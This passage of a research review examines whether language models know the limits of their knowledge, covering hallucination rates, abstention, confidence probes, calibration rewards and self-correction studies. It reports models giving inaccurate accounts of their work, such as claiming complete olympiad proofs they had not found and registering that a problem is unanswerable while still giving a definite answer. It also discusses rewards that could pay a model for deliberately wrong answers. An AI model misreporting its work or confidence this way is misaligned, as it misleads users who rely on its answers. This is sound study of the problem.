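| 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 0.6% | 9 |

A model with no self-knowledge can also have a low hallucination rate. If a model would get 20% of the questions right by answering them all, but declines 90% of them at random, it gives 2% right answers and 8% wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is then 8/98, or about 8%. LFM3-1.7B has the same rate, so the rate alone can't show whether it declines at random. A model this small can't hold many specialist facts, and if it gets fewer than about 7% of the questions right, it gives more wrong answers than right ones even with a rate of 8%.

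To measure discrimination, we would have to make the model answer the questions it declined, because the published scores are the same however many of those it would have got right. Per hundred questions, Argon gave 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones and declined 50, counting partly right answers as declined for simplicity. If it would have got only 5 of those 50 right, its decisions to answer or decline would have an AUROC of 0.93 for separating what it knows from what it doesn't. If it would have got 25 right, the AUROC would be 0.79, and the model would be withholding a third of the answers it could get right.

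The scores are more informative for Fable 5.2. Even if it would have got every declined question wrong, its decisions to answer or decline would have an AUROC of only about 0.71, because it answered 12 of the 21 questions per hundred for which it had no right answer. This AUROC reflects the model's choices rather than what it knows, since it may well be less confident in those 12 answers than in the 79 right ones and still give them.

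Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate also rises with the reasoning setting, from 4% at medium to 11% at high. Longer reasoning may retrieve more facts, or it may lead the model to give answers it would otherwise have withheld.

The differences between developers seem to reflect policy much more than ability. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at its launch in November 2025 that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, and that the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times Claude Haiku 4.5's. A year later, the two companies have changed places. Anthropic's leading models now know far more than Haiku 4.5 did, but they give wrong answers to a larger share of the questions they don't get right. If the hallucination rate mainly reflected how well models recognise what they don't know, Anthropic's models would have become much worse at this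 while improving at almost everything else.

### What happens when a model declines less

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer AA-Omniscience questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. Anthropic used the questions Artificial Analysis had made public, which are not in the revised test, so this score can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 67.

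Mythos 5.1 declined only about 2% of the questions. Its net score of 0.57 therefore implies that it got about 77.5% right and 20.5% wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of about 91%. Claude Fable 5 had shown the same pattern in June, when, according to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first among all the models for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one.

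If the net score hardly changed from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, the newer model must have gained about as many wrong answers as right ones. If the two models also know roughly the same facts, Mythos 5.1 was right about half the time on the questions that only Mythos 5 declined, compared with about 79% of the time over all its answers. Mythos 5 therefore tended to decline questions on which an answer was much less likely to be right, rather than questions at random.

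This estimate is rough. With 600 questions in the public set, the net score has a standard error of about 0.03, which is large if the newer model answered only a few dozen more questions. The newer model may also know more than the older one. If so, some of its extra right answers come from new knowledge, and the older model's refusals were even better placed than the estimate suggests.

Whether Mythos 5.1 is worse for users depends on how they use its answers. The extra answers are 50% accurate, so they don't change the net score. They would help someone who wants a first guess and checks everything, but harm someone who takes each answer as true. But a model that declines 2% of the questions and gets 20% wrong gives almost no warning by abstaining, even if its confidence ratings would be informative when requested.

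### Features for familiar names

Researchers have looked inside smaller models to find out what makes them answer or decline. A model's internal activations are hard to read directly, so Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that approximates the activations h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

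h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. For any piece of text, nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers can look at which texts activate a feature and guess what it represents. They can also add more of d to the activations while the model runs and see how its behaviour changes.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, about films, cities, songs and sports players. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active mainly on known names and others mainly on unknown ones, across all four kinds of entity. Strengthening an unknown-name feature made the chat version of the model decline to answer questions about entities it knew, while strengthening a known-name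 feature led it to make up facts about entities it didn't know.

They had found these features in the version of the model that Google had trained only to predict text, which does not usually decline to answer questions, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model had already learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones by predicting text, and that later training connected this distinction to saying "I don't know".

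*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces more of the process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It compares a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays with the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Haiku declines by default, because a user's question activates a set of "can't answer" features. A familiar name activates other features that suppress these, so the model answers that Jordan plays basketball. Nothing suppresses them for Batkin, so the model replies that it doesn't have the information. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model gave an invented answer.

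In simplified form, the model declines when

D − w × F > 0

where D is the strength of the default, F is how familiar the name is, and w is how strongly familiarity suppresses the default. Training could make a model more or less cautious by changing D or w, without improving F at all. This would explain how models with similar knowledge could have very different hallucination rates.

### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

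The weakness of this mechanism is that F concerns the name rather than the fact being asked about. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default, and the model then had to produce an answer. The paper it chose was from the right field and period, as a plausible guess would be. The model declined to answer the same question about a less famous researcher.

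To see how this affects discrimination, suppose we ask a model 100 questions about people. In 40, the name is familiar and the model has stored the fact. In another 20, the name is familiar but the fact is missing. In the last 40, the model knows neither the name nor anything else about the person. If the model decides whether to answer by familiarity alone, it answers 40 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 40.

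Over the whole set, this looks like respectable self-knowledge. The hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If we use familiarity as the model's confidence, each right answer beats the 40 unfamiliar cases and ties with the 20 familiar ones where the fact is missing, so the AUROC is

(40 + 20/2) / 60 ≈ 0.83

But among the 60 questions with familiar names, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model is good at distinguishing unfamiliar names from familiar ones, but it can't identify which facts it lacks about the people whose names are familiar. This would fit the strong version of the claim, and Kruger and Dunning expected the same pattern in people.

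PopQA measures rarity by how often people look up the subject, which is close to how familiar the name is. Kandpal and colleagues counted how often the subject and the answer occur together, which is closer to the chance that the model has learned the fact. A mechanism based on names would follow the first measure, so it would make most of its errors on questions where the subject is often looked up but rarely appears with the answer. For example, almost no document mentions which primary school a famous footballer attended.

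AA-Omniscience has many questions of this kind. One asks which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on an expression called super.prop. JavaScript is very familiar to language models, but few pages discuss that detail. In the questions about Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, by contrast, the names themselves are obscure. This difference may partly explain why Mythos Preview declined more than half of the Wikipedia questions while its successor, Mythos 5.1, declined almost none of those in AA-Omniscience. This is only a guess, because the models are different and the two tests may also differ in how they let the model decline.

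### How far these studies apply to current models

Ferrando and colleagues studied models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was Anthropic's small model in late 2024. The division between familiar and unfamiliar names probably still exists in larger models, because it is useful for predicting text and appeared in models from different developers. It is less clear how much this division still determines whether a model answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to make that decision while processing the question, but the models now at the top of the leaderboard can reason at length first. They can try to recall a fact, notice that they produce several different candidates, and decline to answer.

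The methods also have gaps. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their approach gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the default they describe may be one of several mechanisms. Ferrando and colleagues left out entities that fell between known and unknown. This made the features easier to find, but it excluded the entities at the limit of the model's ability, where a signal for familiar names should be least reliable.

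There is also evidence that models have more information than familiarity alone. Ferrando and colleagues found other features in the chat model that partly predicted whether its answer would be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia. Familiarity could account for much of that, since it reached 0.83 by itself in the invented example, but probably not all of it.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is harder to explain by names alone. Most AA-Omniscience questions mention a law, a programming language or a material that any large model has seen many times, yet Argon declined or partially answered about half of them and got only 2% wrong. If it always answered when it recognised a name, it would have answered far more questions and made far more errors. Random refusals are also a very unlikely explanation. Of the answers Argon gave, 96% were right, so if it had declined questions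 at random, it would have been able to answer about 96% of the whole test. That would put it well ahead of Fable 5.2, which it trails in accuracy by 31 points. Argon must therefore have some usable signal about which facts it knows, as well as which names, though its scores don't show how many right answers it withheld to keep its errors so low.

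## Does self-knowledge learned on familiar questions carry over to unfamiliar ones?

A developer can teach a model about its own limits by asking it thousands of questions, recording which ones it gets right, and training it to predict those results. The predictions are most useful if they also hold for kinds of questions that the training didn't include. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor lost much of its predictive power on tasks other than trivia, but their experiment didn't show what it had learned from the trivia. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in ten small open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*.

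### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

The models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, without writing out any reasoning. Their accuracy on a question was the probability they gave to the right option. Output consistency measured how strongly their probabilities favoured a single option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, with H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

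Here pⱼ is the probability of option j, M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

Before any training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of getting a question right. The correlation between these percentages and true accuracy was only 0.04. They then trained each model, together with a probe on its final layer, to predict its accuracy before answering. On questions from topics left out of the training, such as ophthalmology or philosophy, the correlation was 0.73. Some of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of written percentages.

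Yax and colleagues then found that Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on medical questions correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The model predicted success on questions it nearly always got right, but also on many it nearly always got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score for random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

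Three simple cases show how this can happen.

| Probabilities for four options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each other option | 97% | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other option | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 25% | 0 |

An estimate based on consistency can't separate the first two cases. Suppose that, among the training questions with a consistency of 0.88, 80% are like the first case and 20% are like the second. The best single estimate is then 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 78%, which is 77 points too high for questions like the second case. The model would also predict higher accuracy on these questions than on those where it guesses, even though its guesses are sometimes right. Training the model on its own results therefore hasn't removed the problem with firm false beliefs.

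On arithmetic, the same model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99, against 0.84 for consistency). The researchers think this is because the arithmetic test was much closer to the training. Training covered adding and subtracting one-digit numbers and multiplying by longer ones, while the test covered multiplying by one-digit numbers.

To check this explanation, the researchers tested every trained model on every question set. Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on academic and medical ones. Models trained on academic or medical questions made predictions that followed consistency on every set, including arithmetic, so arithmetic isn't a special case. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled its 100 nearest training questions, the more the predictions followed consistency instead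 of accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so this measure of distance explains only about a quarter of the variation.

Yax and colleagues call the consistency signal first-person knowledge and the accuracy signal third-person knowledge. The models learned early in training to detect their own consistency, which they can do on any question. They learned later how often they succeed on particular kinds of question. An outsider could also learn this by watching them, and the knowledge didn't extend far beyond those kinds. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so the consistency signal isn't just a copy of the probabilities the model is about to output.

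The signal that transfers can still warn users when a model is uncertain, as it is on many questions at the limit of its ability. It misses confident errors, and the study doesn't report how many of the models' errors were confident.

The experiments also don't show how larger models behave, or models that can reason before making the estimate. Most of the ten models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and all ran in a compressed form. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem, because a model can put nearly all of its probability on one tempting wrong option.

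### Evidence from larger models

The closest test on larger models is Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, they were given each answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they rated their confidence.

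In the four models that answered without reasoning first, confidence ratings only weakly predicted which answers were right. Numerical ratings had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the models' token probabilities. The ratings better predicted which answers the model would later withhold. The median difference between the AUROCs for withholding and correctness was 0.20 for numerical ratings and 0.02 for token probabilities.

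That difference doesn't prove much by itself. If a model withheld every answer with a confidence below 70%, its confidence would predict its choices perfectly, even if it poorly predicted whether the answers were right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the model's choices but was barely better than chance at predicting whether its answers were right. The four reasoning models showed the same general pattern, including on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

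Yax and colleagues suggest that a model's willingness to stand by an answer may be comparable to consistency, but the two aren't identical. Kumaran also didn't train the models or compare familiar questions with unfamiliar ones. The results support the idea that stated confidence in larger models mostly reflects something about the model's own state. They don't show whether a frontier model trained to predict its accuracy would also fall back on consistency in a new subject.

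### Probes that read only the question

If a model's activations contain a general signal of success, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. They then took the average activations for questions the model went on to get right, μ₊, and for those it got wrong, μ₋. The probe scores a new question by how far its activations h lie along the line from one average to the other:

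score = (h − μ) · w / |w|, with w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ is the midpoint between the averages. The researchers trained the probe on trivia and compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
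| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the classifier did slightly better than the probe, so it could learn which trivia questions a model fails without using the model's internal state. But it lost most of this advantage on other subjects, while the probe kept working on several of them. Yax and colleagues similarly found that a model's record on particular topics transfers poorly, while a signal from its internal state transfers better.

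A trained probe is not always better than asking the model how confident it is. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, was an exception on simple arithmetic, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for its probe.

The trivia probe hardly worked on school mathematics problems, and training it on more trivia didn't help. The models do carry some signal about the mathematics problems, because probes trained on those problems did reasonably well. The directions learned from the smaller sets of questions were mostly at right angles to one another, apart from a few pairs such as cities and birth years. The probes seem to have found several related signals for facts rather than a single signal of competence across all kinds of work.

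The probe's score was lowest on questions to which the model replied "I don't know" and highest on the birth years of famous people, such as Darwin and Einstein. But fame could also lead to a high score when the model's answer was wrong. Mistral 7B answered that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882, and that question had one of the highest scores of any it got wrong. The model recognized Milne's name without having his birth year, much as in the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

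### Changing a problem slightly

In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale (2026) tests whether models keep the same view of their ability when a problem changes slightly. Each model had to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that it was sure it could solve, and confirm this in a separate step. Kale then replaced technical terms with equivalent ones, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changed the numbers by about 15%. Experts checked that the new versions were still solvable and removed those that had become harder. The model then had to solve each remaining version or declare it infeasible.

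Each of the four models received 408 altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declared 46% of them infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both 79%. Kale concludes that the models' self-knowledge was inflated because they had memorised the original problems and mistaken this for an ability to solve that type of problem.

The evidence does not fully support this explanation for the striking instability. The scores record the models' verdicts, not whether they could solve either version. If a model could solve the altered problems, its original confidence was justified and its mistake was losing it. Models made the same kind of error on Kadavath and colleagues' last-word task.

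The change in the request may also have affected the models' answers. Kale first asked the models for problems they could solve, which invites a "yes", and later offered "infeasible" as an option. To separate this effect from that of altering the problems, we would need to know how often models reject their own unaltered problems in the final format. The reported scores for a second measure, disagreement among versions of the same problem, are inconsistent. Claude's scores in the four subjects average about 0.42, but the paper gives its total as 0.32.

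The experiment shows that a model's verdict on one problem may not hold for a close variant. This makes it risky to test a model's judgement on a few examples and then rely on it for similar work.

### A reward for honest probabilities

These studies read or test a signal that is already in the model. Developers can also change what the model says, by rewarding it for accurate confidence. In the usual training for reasoning, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, whatever confidence the model has. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had the model state a probability q that its answer was right, and used the reward

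reward = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is a penalty that is zero only if the model states the answer's true chance of being right, q = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the model scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The other term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also scores higher by giving its best answer.

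The Brier term would not work alone, because a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that strategy earns zero, which is less than an honest attempt with any chance of success earns on average. A logarithmic penalty, another common way of scoring probabilities, could reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. For example, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would earn an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn zero.

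Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs from many questions. They tested the model on these questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / AUROC / calibration error | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy / AUROC / calibration error |
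|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 40% / 0.54 / 0.53 | 53% / 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63% / 0.50 / 0.37 | 54% / 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62% / 0.69 / 0.03 | 56% / 0.68 / 0.21 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy, and its benefits extended to the unfamiliar questions. But the calibration error there was still 21 points, seven times as large as on HotpotQA. Discrimination hardly fell, so the error came mainly from the overall level of confidence. A user could correct much of it with a modest set of marked examples from the new subject.

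Transfer was weaker when the researchers trained the model on mathematics instead. The model's AUROC fell from 0.67 on mathematics to 0.60 on other subjects, and its calibration error rose from 10 points to 25. The researchers also trained a separate classifier to judge the answers of a model that had received the ordinary reward. The classifier's AUROC was 0.78 on mathematics but only 0.55 on other subjects, apparently because it had learned what mistakes in mathematics look like.

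The calibration error of 0.03 also makes the trained model look better than it is. A model that always stated 62% confidence on HotpotQA would have a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for the trained model. The reward taught the model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but much of the improvement came from learning how often it is right overall.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a later experiment on a small agent, shows the same effect more clearly. It trained the agent with several rewards of this type on simulated household tasks, where only 5.7% of the agent's steps counted as successful. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, and the paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to this drop. The AUROC for early steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

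Damani and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the reward or from asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. When they asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 points even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. They acknowledge that the model trained with the Brier term can still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

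### Why models rarely try low confidence

The reward has worked less well in models that had already learned to reason. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied it to Qwen3-8B and found that the calibration error fell but the AUROC did not rise. The trained model still showed the hard-easy effect that the training was meant to remove. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%.

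They trace this to the confidence that models state before training. In each of the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If the model states the value cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the push towards or away from that value is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the average reward for stating cᵢ and J is the average over all values. A model that states 20% confidence once in a thousand answers therefore receives only a tiny push towards 20%, even on questions where that would be the best estimate. It learns instead to shift between a few high values, which improves average calibration without separating right answers from wrong ones.

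Their remedy is a preliminary stage in which the model learns from examples with a wide range of confidence. For each question, the researchers sample 50 responses and give each response the target

target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 that are right) + 0.5 × C

If 40 of the 50 responses are right, the target confidence is 90% for a right response and 40% for a wrong one. The targets still average 80%, the true success rate, but the model also learns to distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones. It learns confidence from all the responses but imitates the reasoning only in the right ones. On 16 sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, adding this stage improved calibration and discrimination for all five training methods the researchers tried.

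*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that trained models keep giving the same few confidence values to both right and wrong answers. It attributes this to having the model write its confidence as a number, and proposes reading confidence directly from the model's output probabilities instead. Training could then adjust confidence without the model first having to try each value. These experiments all used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, but if larger models also start with a narrow range of high confidence, they should have the same problem.

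### Questions nobody can answer

Training can also make a model less willing to decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some rest on false assumptions, and others omit something essential, such as a question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took ordinary test problems and deleted the information before the final question.

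Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was about as likely to decline as the version with 8 billion. Reasoning training made things worse. Two reasoning models declined 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They declined less often even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. They often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

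Both models had learned to reason mainly by imitating written solutions, so they don't directly show the effect of rewards. The Tülu 3 models are more informative because their developers released a version after each stage of training. In most situations, these models got better at declining to answer during the earlier stages, then worse after the stage that rewarded right answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that such scoring encourages guessing.

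Letting one of the reasoning models use 4,096 tokens instead of 512 improved its accuracy but made it no more likely to decline, and on one question set less likely. Its written reasoning often included doubts, but it still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also got models to decline more often, with little increase in unnecessary refusals, just by describing in the instructions the situations that call for declining.

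So at least part of the failure lies in how models respond when they are uncertain. The test also measures whether a model recognizes that a question lacks necessary information, which is different from recognizing the limits of its own knowledge. Nobody, for example, can calculate the dog's dose without its weight. The results are from 2024 and 2025 models and may be out of date, since the large differences between developers on AA-Omniscience suggest that willingness to decline can change quickly.

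### Training a model to say whether it knows

Park and colleagues also used their pair of requests, a trivia question and a separate question about whether the model knows the answer, to train models. They rewarded the two replies together:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

Saying "yes" scores 2p on average, where p is the chance of being right, and saying "no" always scores 1, so the model should say "yes" when p is above 50%. It gains nothing by giving a wrong answer on purpose, since "no" scores the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

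Over many rounds, the researchers made slightly altered copies of the model, scored each copy, and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. They used this method instead of the standard one, which computes how each weight should change, because the reward depends on two separate conversations.

They measured the result with d′, their measure that corrects for a general lean towards "yes":

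d′ = z(share of "yes" when right) − z(share of "yes" when wrong)

Here z converts a share into a position on a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means that the replies carry no information. Training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and from 0.04 to 0.92 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95. The comparison favours the small models because they had been trained on this kind of trivia question with this exact pair of requests.

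The improvement carried over to other question sets and to languages other than English. It also appeared for invented facts that the researchers had taught a model before training it on trivia. The model's trivia results couldn't have shown it which invented facts it had learned, so it must have used some internal signal. That signal could be the consistency of its outputs, since consistency transfers to new subjects and is low for facts a model hasn't learned. If so, the training still wouldn't help with confident errors.

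### Expressing doubt instead of declining

Yona and colleagues accept that models may never separate all their right answers from their wrong ones, and propose a different goal, *faithful uncertainty*. The doubt a model expresses should match how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This measure is close to output consistency, the signal that transferred best in the experiments of Yax and colleagues. Models would therefore be reporting something they can detect in themselves, even in an unfamiliar subject.

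Giving uncertain answers as best guesses would also avoid some of the loss from abstaining. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. If it withholds them all, the user loses 60 right answers. If it states them all as facts, the user gets 40 errors without warning. If it gives them all as best guesses, the user gets the 60 right answers and knows that all 100 need checking. The user has to do that checking, so this is less helpful to someone who can't.

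Yona and colleagues see several obstacles to teaching a model when to hedge. Examples of suitable hedging go out of date as the model learns, because further training may teach it facts it was right to hedge on before. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, which would look like self-knowledge but wouldn't depend on whether the model knows the answer.

They also answer the objection that users prefer confident replies, arguing that a model can mark a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging everything else. That seems right for isolated facts, but it would be harder in a long argument where each step depends on the one before.

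A model that expressed its uncertainty perfectly faithfully could still make confident errors. If it gives the same wrong answer to a medical question every time, by this definition it should state that answer without expressing doubt. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will remove them.

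## Can models find their own mistakes on problems they can barely solve?

If an answer depends on written steps, as a proof or a program does, a model may be able to find an error by checking them, even if it was confident in the answer. To fix the error, it has to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the faulty step and correct it. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others.

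### The early experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. The models did this for up to two rounds, with no outside information about whether they were right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of simple mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

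Earlier studies reported large gains from similar procedures, but they used the answer key to stop the models from revising right answers. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense test rose to 89.7%. Most of this gain requires no ability to find mistakes. The test has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random alternative, then tried another if that was also wrong, would fix half the errors and score 87.9%.

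The wording of the request also mattered. Llama 2 got 62.0% of the GSM8K problems right at first. After one round, its accuracy fell to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. The models seem to have responded partly to the suggestion that something was wrong.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding an error separately from correcting it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, where one step might drop a word from the list. They then asked other models to identify the first wrong step or say that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time, although people without special training almost always agreed on where the errors were.

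When the researchers told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it continue from there, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step fixed only 5% to 22%. PaLM 2 could therefore correct many of its own errors when it was told where they were. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating errors in students' work even when given a correct solution.

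Reasoning models often recheck a step before giving an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen3 models checked their work unprompted in 73% to 96% of cases. A separate round of self-checking did not improve their results, though it helped some older models a little. We would expect this if the errors left in a reasoning model's final answer are the ones its own checks already missed.

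On open research problems, correction can fail even after a model has located the flaw. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that combines many model calls to write and criticise proofs. The system often got stuck trying to patch one flaw and came no closer to a complete proof. This finding is tentative because it comes from a model's reading of the logs, but it is plausible because identifying the faulty step isn't enough to fix a proof if the whole approach is wrong.

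### When a check is easier than a solution

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Like the factors of a large number, it is much easier to check than to find. Checking a route through 20 points only requires confirming that each point appears once and that the network contains the 20 connections it uses, while finding a valid route may require searching through about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orders.

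*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter model to tell valid cycles from invalid ones. The model learned to do this accurately but could not produce a single valid cycle. A model can therefore detect errors on a problem it cannot solve at all, at least when it has been trained to do a mechanical check.

Solutions to equations are also easier to check than to find, but this is only partly true of proofs. A reader can check each step separately, but may need to know the field well to see that a step doesn't follow. For facts, checking means recognising a statement instead of recalling it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that the models could verify these facts better than produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure to them in training.

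This gap is hard to measure on difficult problems. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. They consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. But a grader that accepts every step will match the share that was right, and if only 40% of the steps are right, one that rejects every step will judge 60% correctly. A model may therefore need very little skill to judge more steps correctly than it got right on such problems.

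Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoided this problem by measuring separately how often a checker accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models as both solvers and checkers, and defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it in 64 attempts each. As problems got harder, the checkers accepted fewer of the right answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Stronger solvers' errors were harder to detect.

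This is evidence against a collapse in error detection, though it pools the errors of many models and doesn't isolate each checker's own. Even so, a checker that rejects wrong answers equally well at every level of difficulty becomes less useful on hard problems, because there are fewer right answers to accept. Let p be the solver's accuracy, a the share of right answers the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is

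p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 90% of the time, 96% of the accepted answers are right. If the solver is right 10% of the time, only 23% are. If the checker also rejects more right answers, as in the experiment, and accepts only 50% of them, the figure falls to 16%. Most accepted answers are then wrong, even though the checker still rejects 70% of wrong answers.

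### Grading olympiad proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each model made four attempts at each problem, and experts marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum total of 42. The best model averaged 12.6, and most scored about 2 or less.

The models claimed to have solved the problem in every attempt except two, both by o3 on the second problem, in which it said it couldn't produce a rigorous solution. Petrov and colleagues point out that human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. But the instructions asked for complete proofs, which may have encouraged the models to present their attempts as complete.

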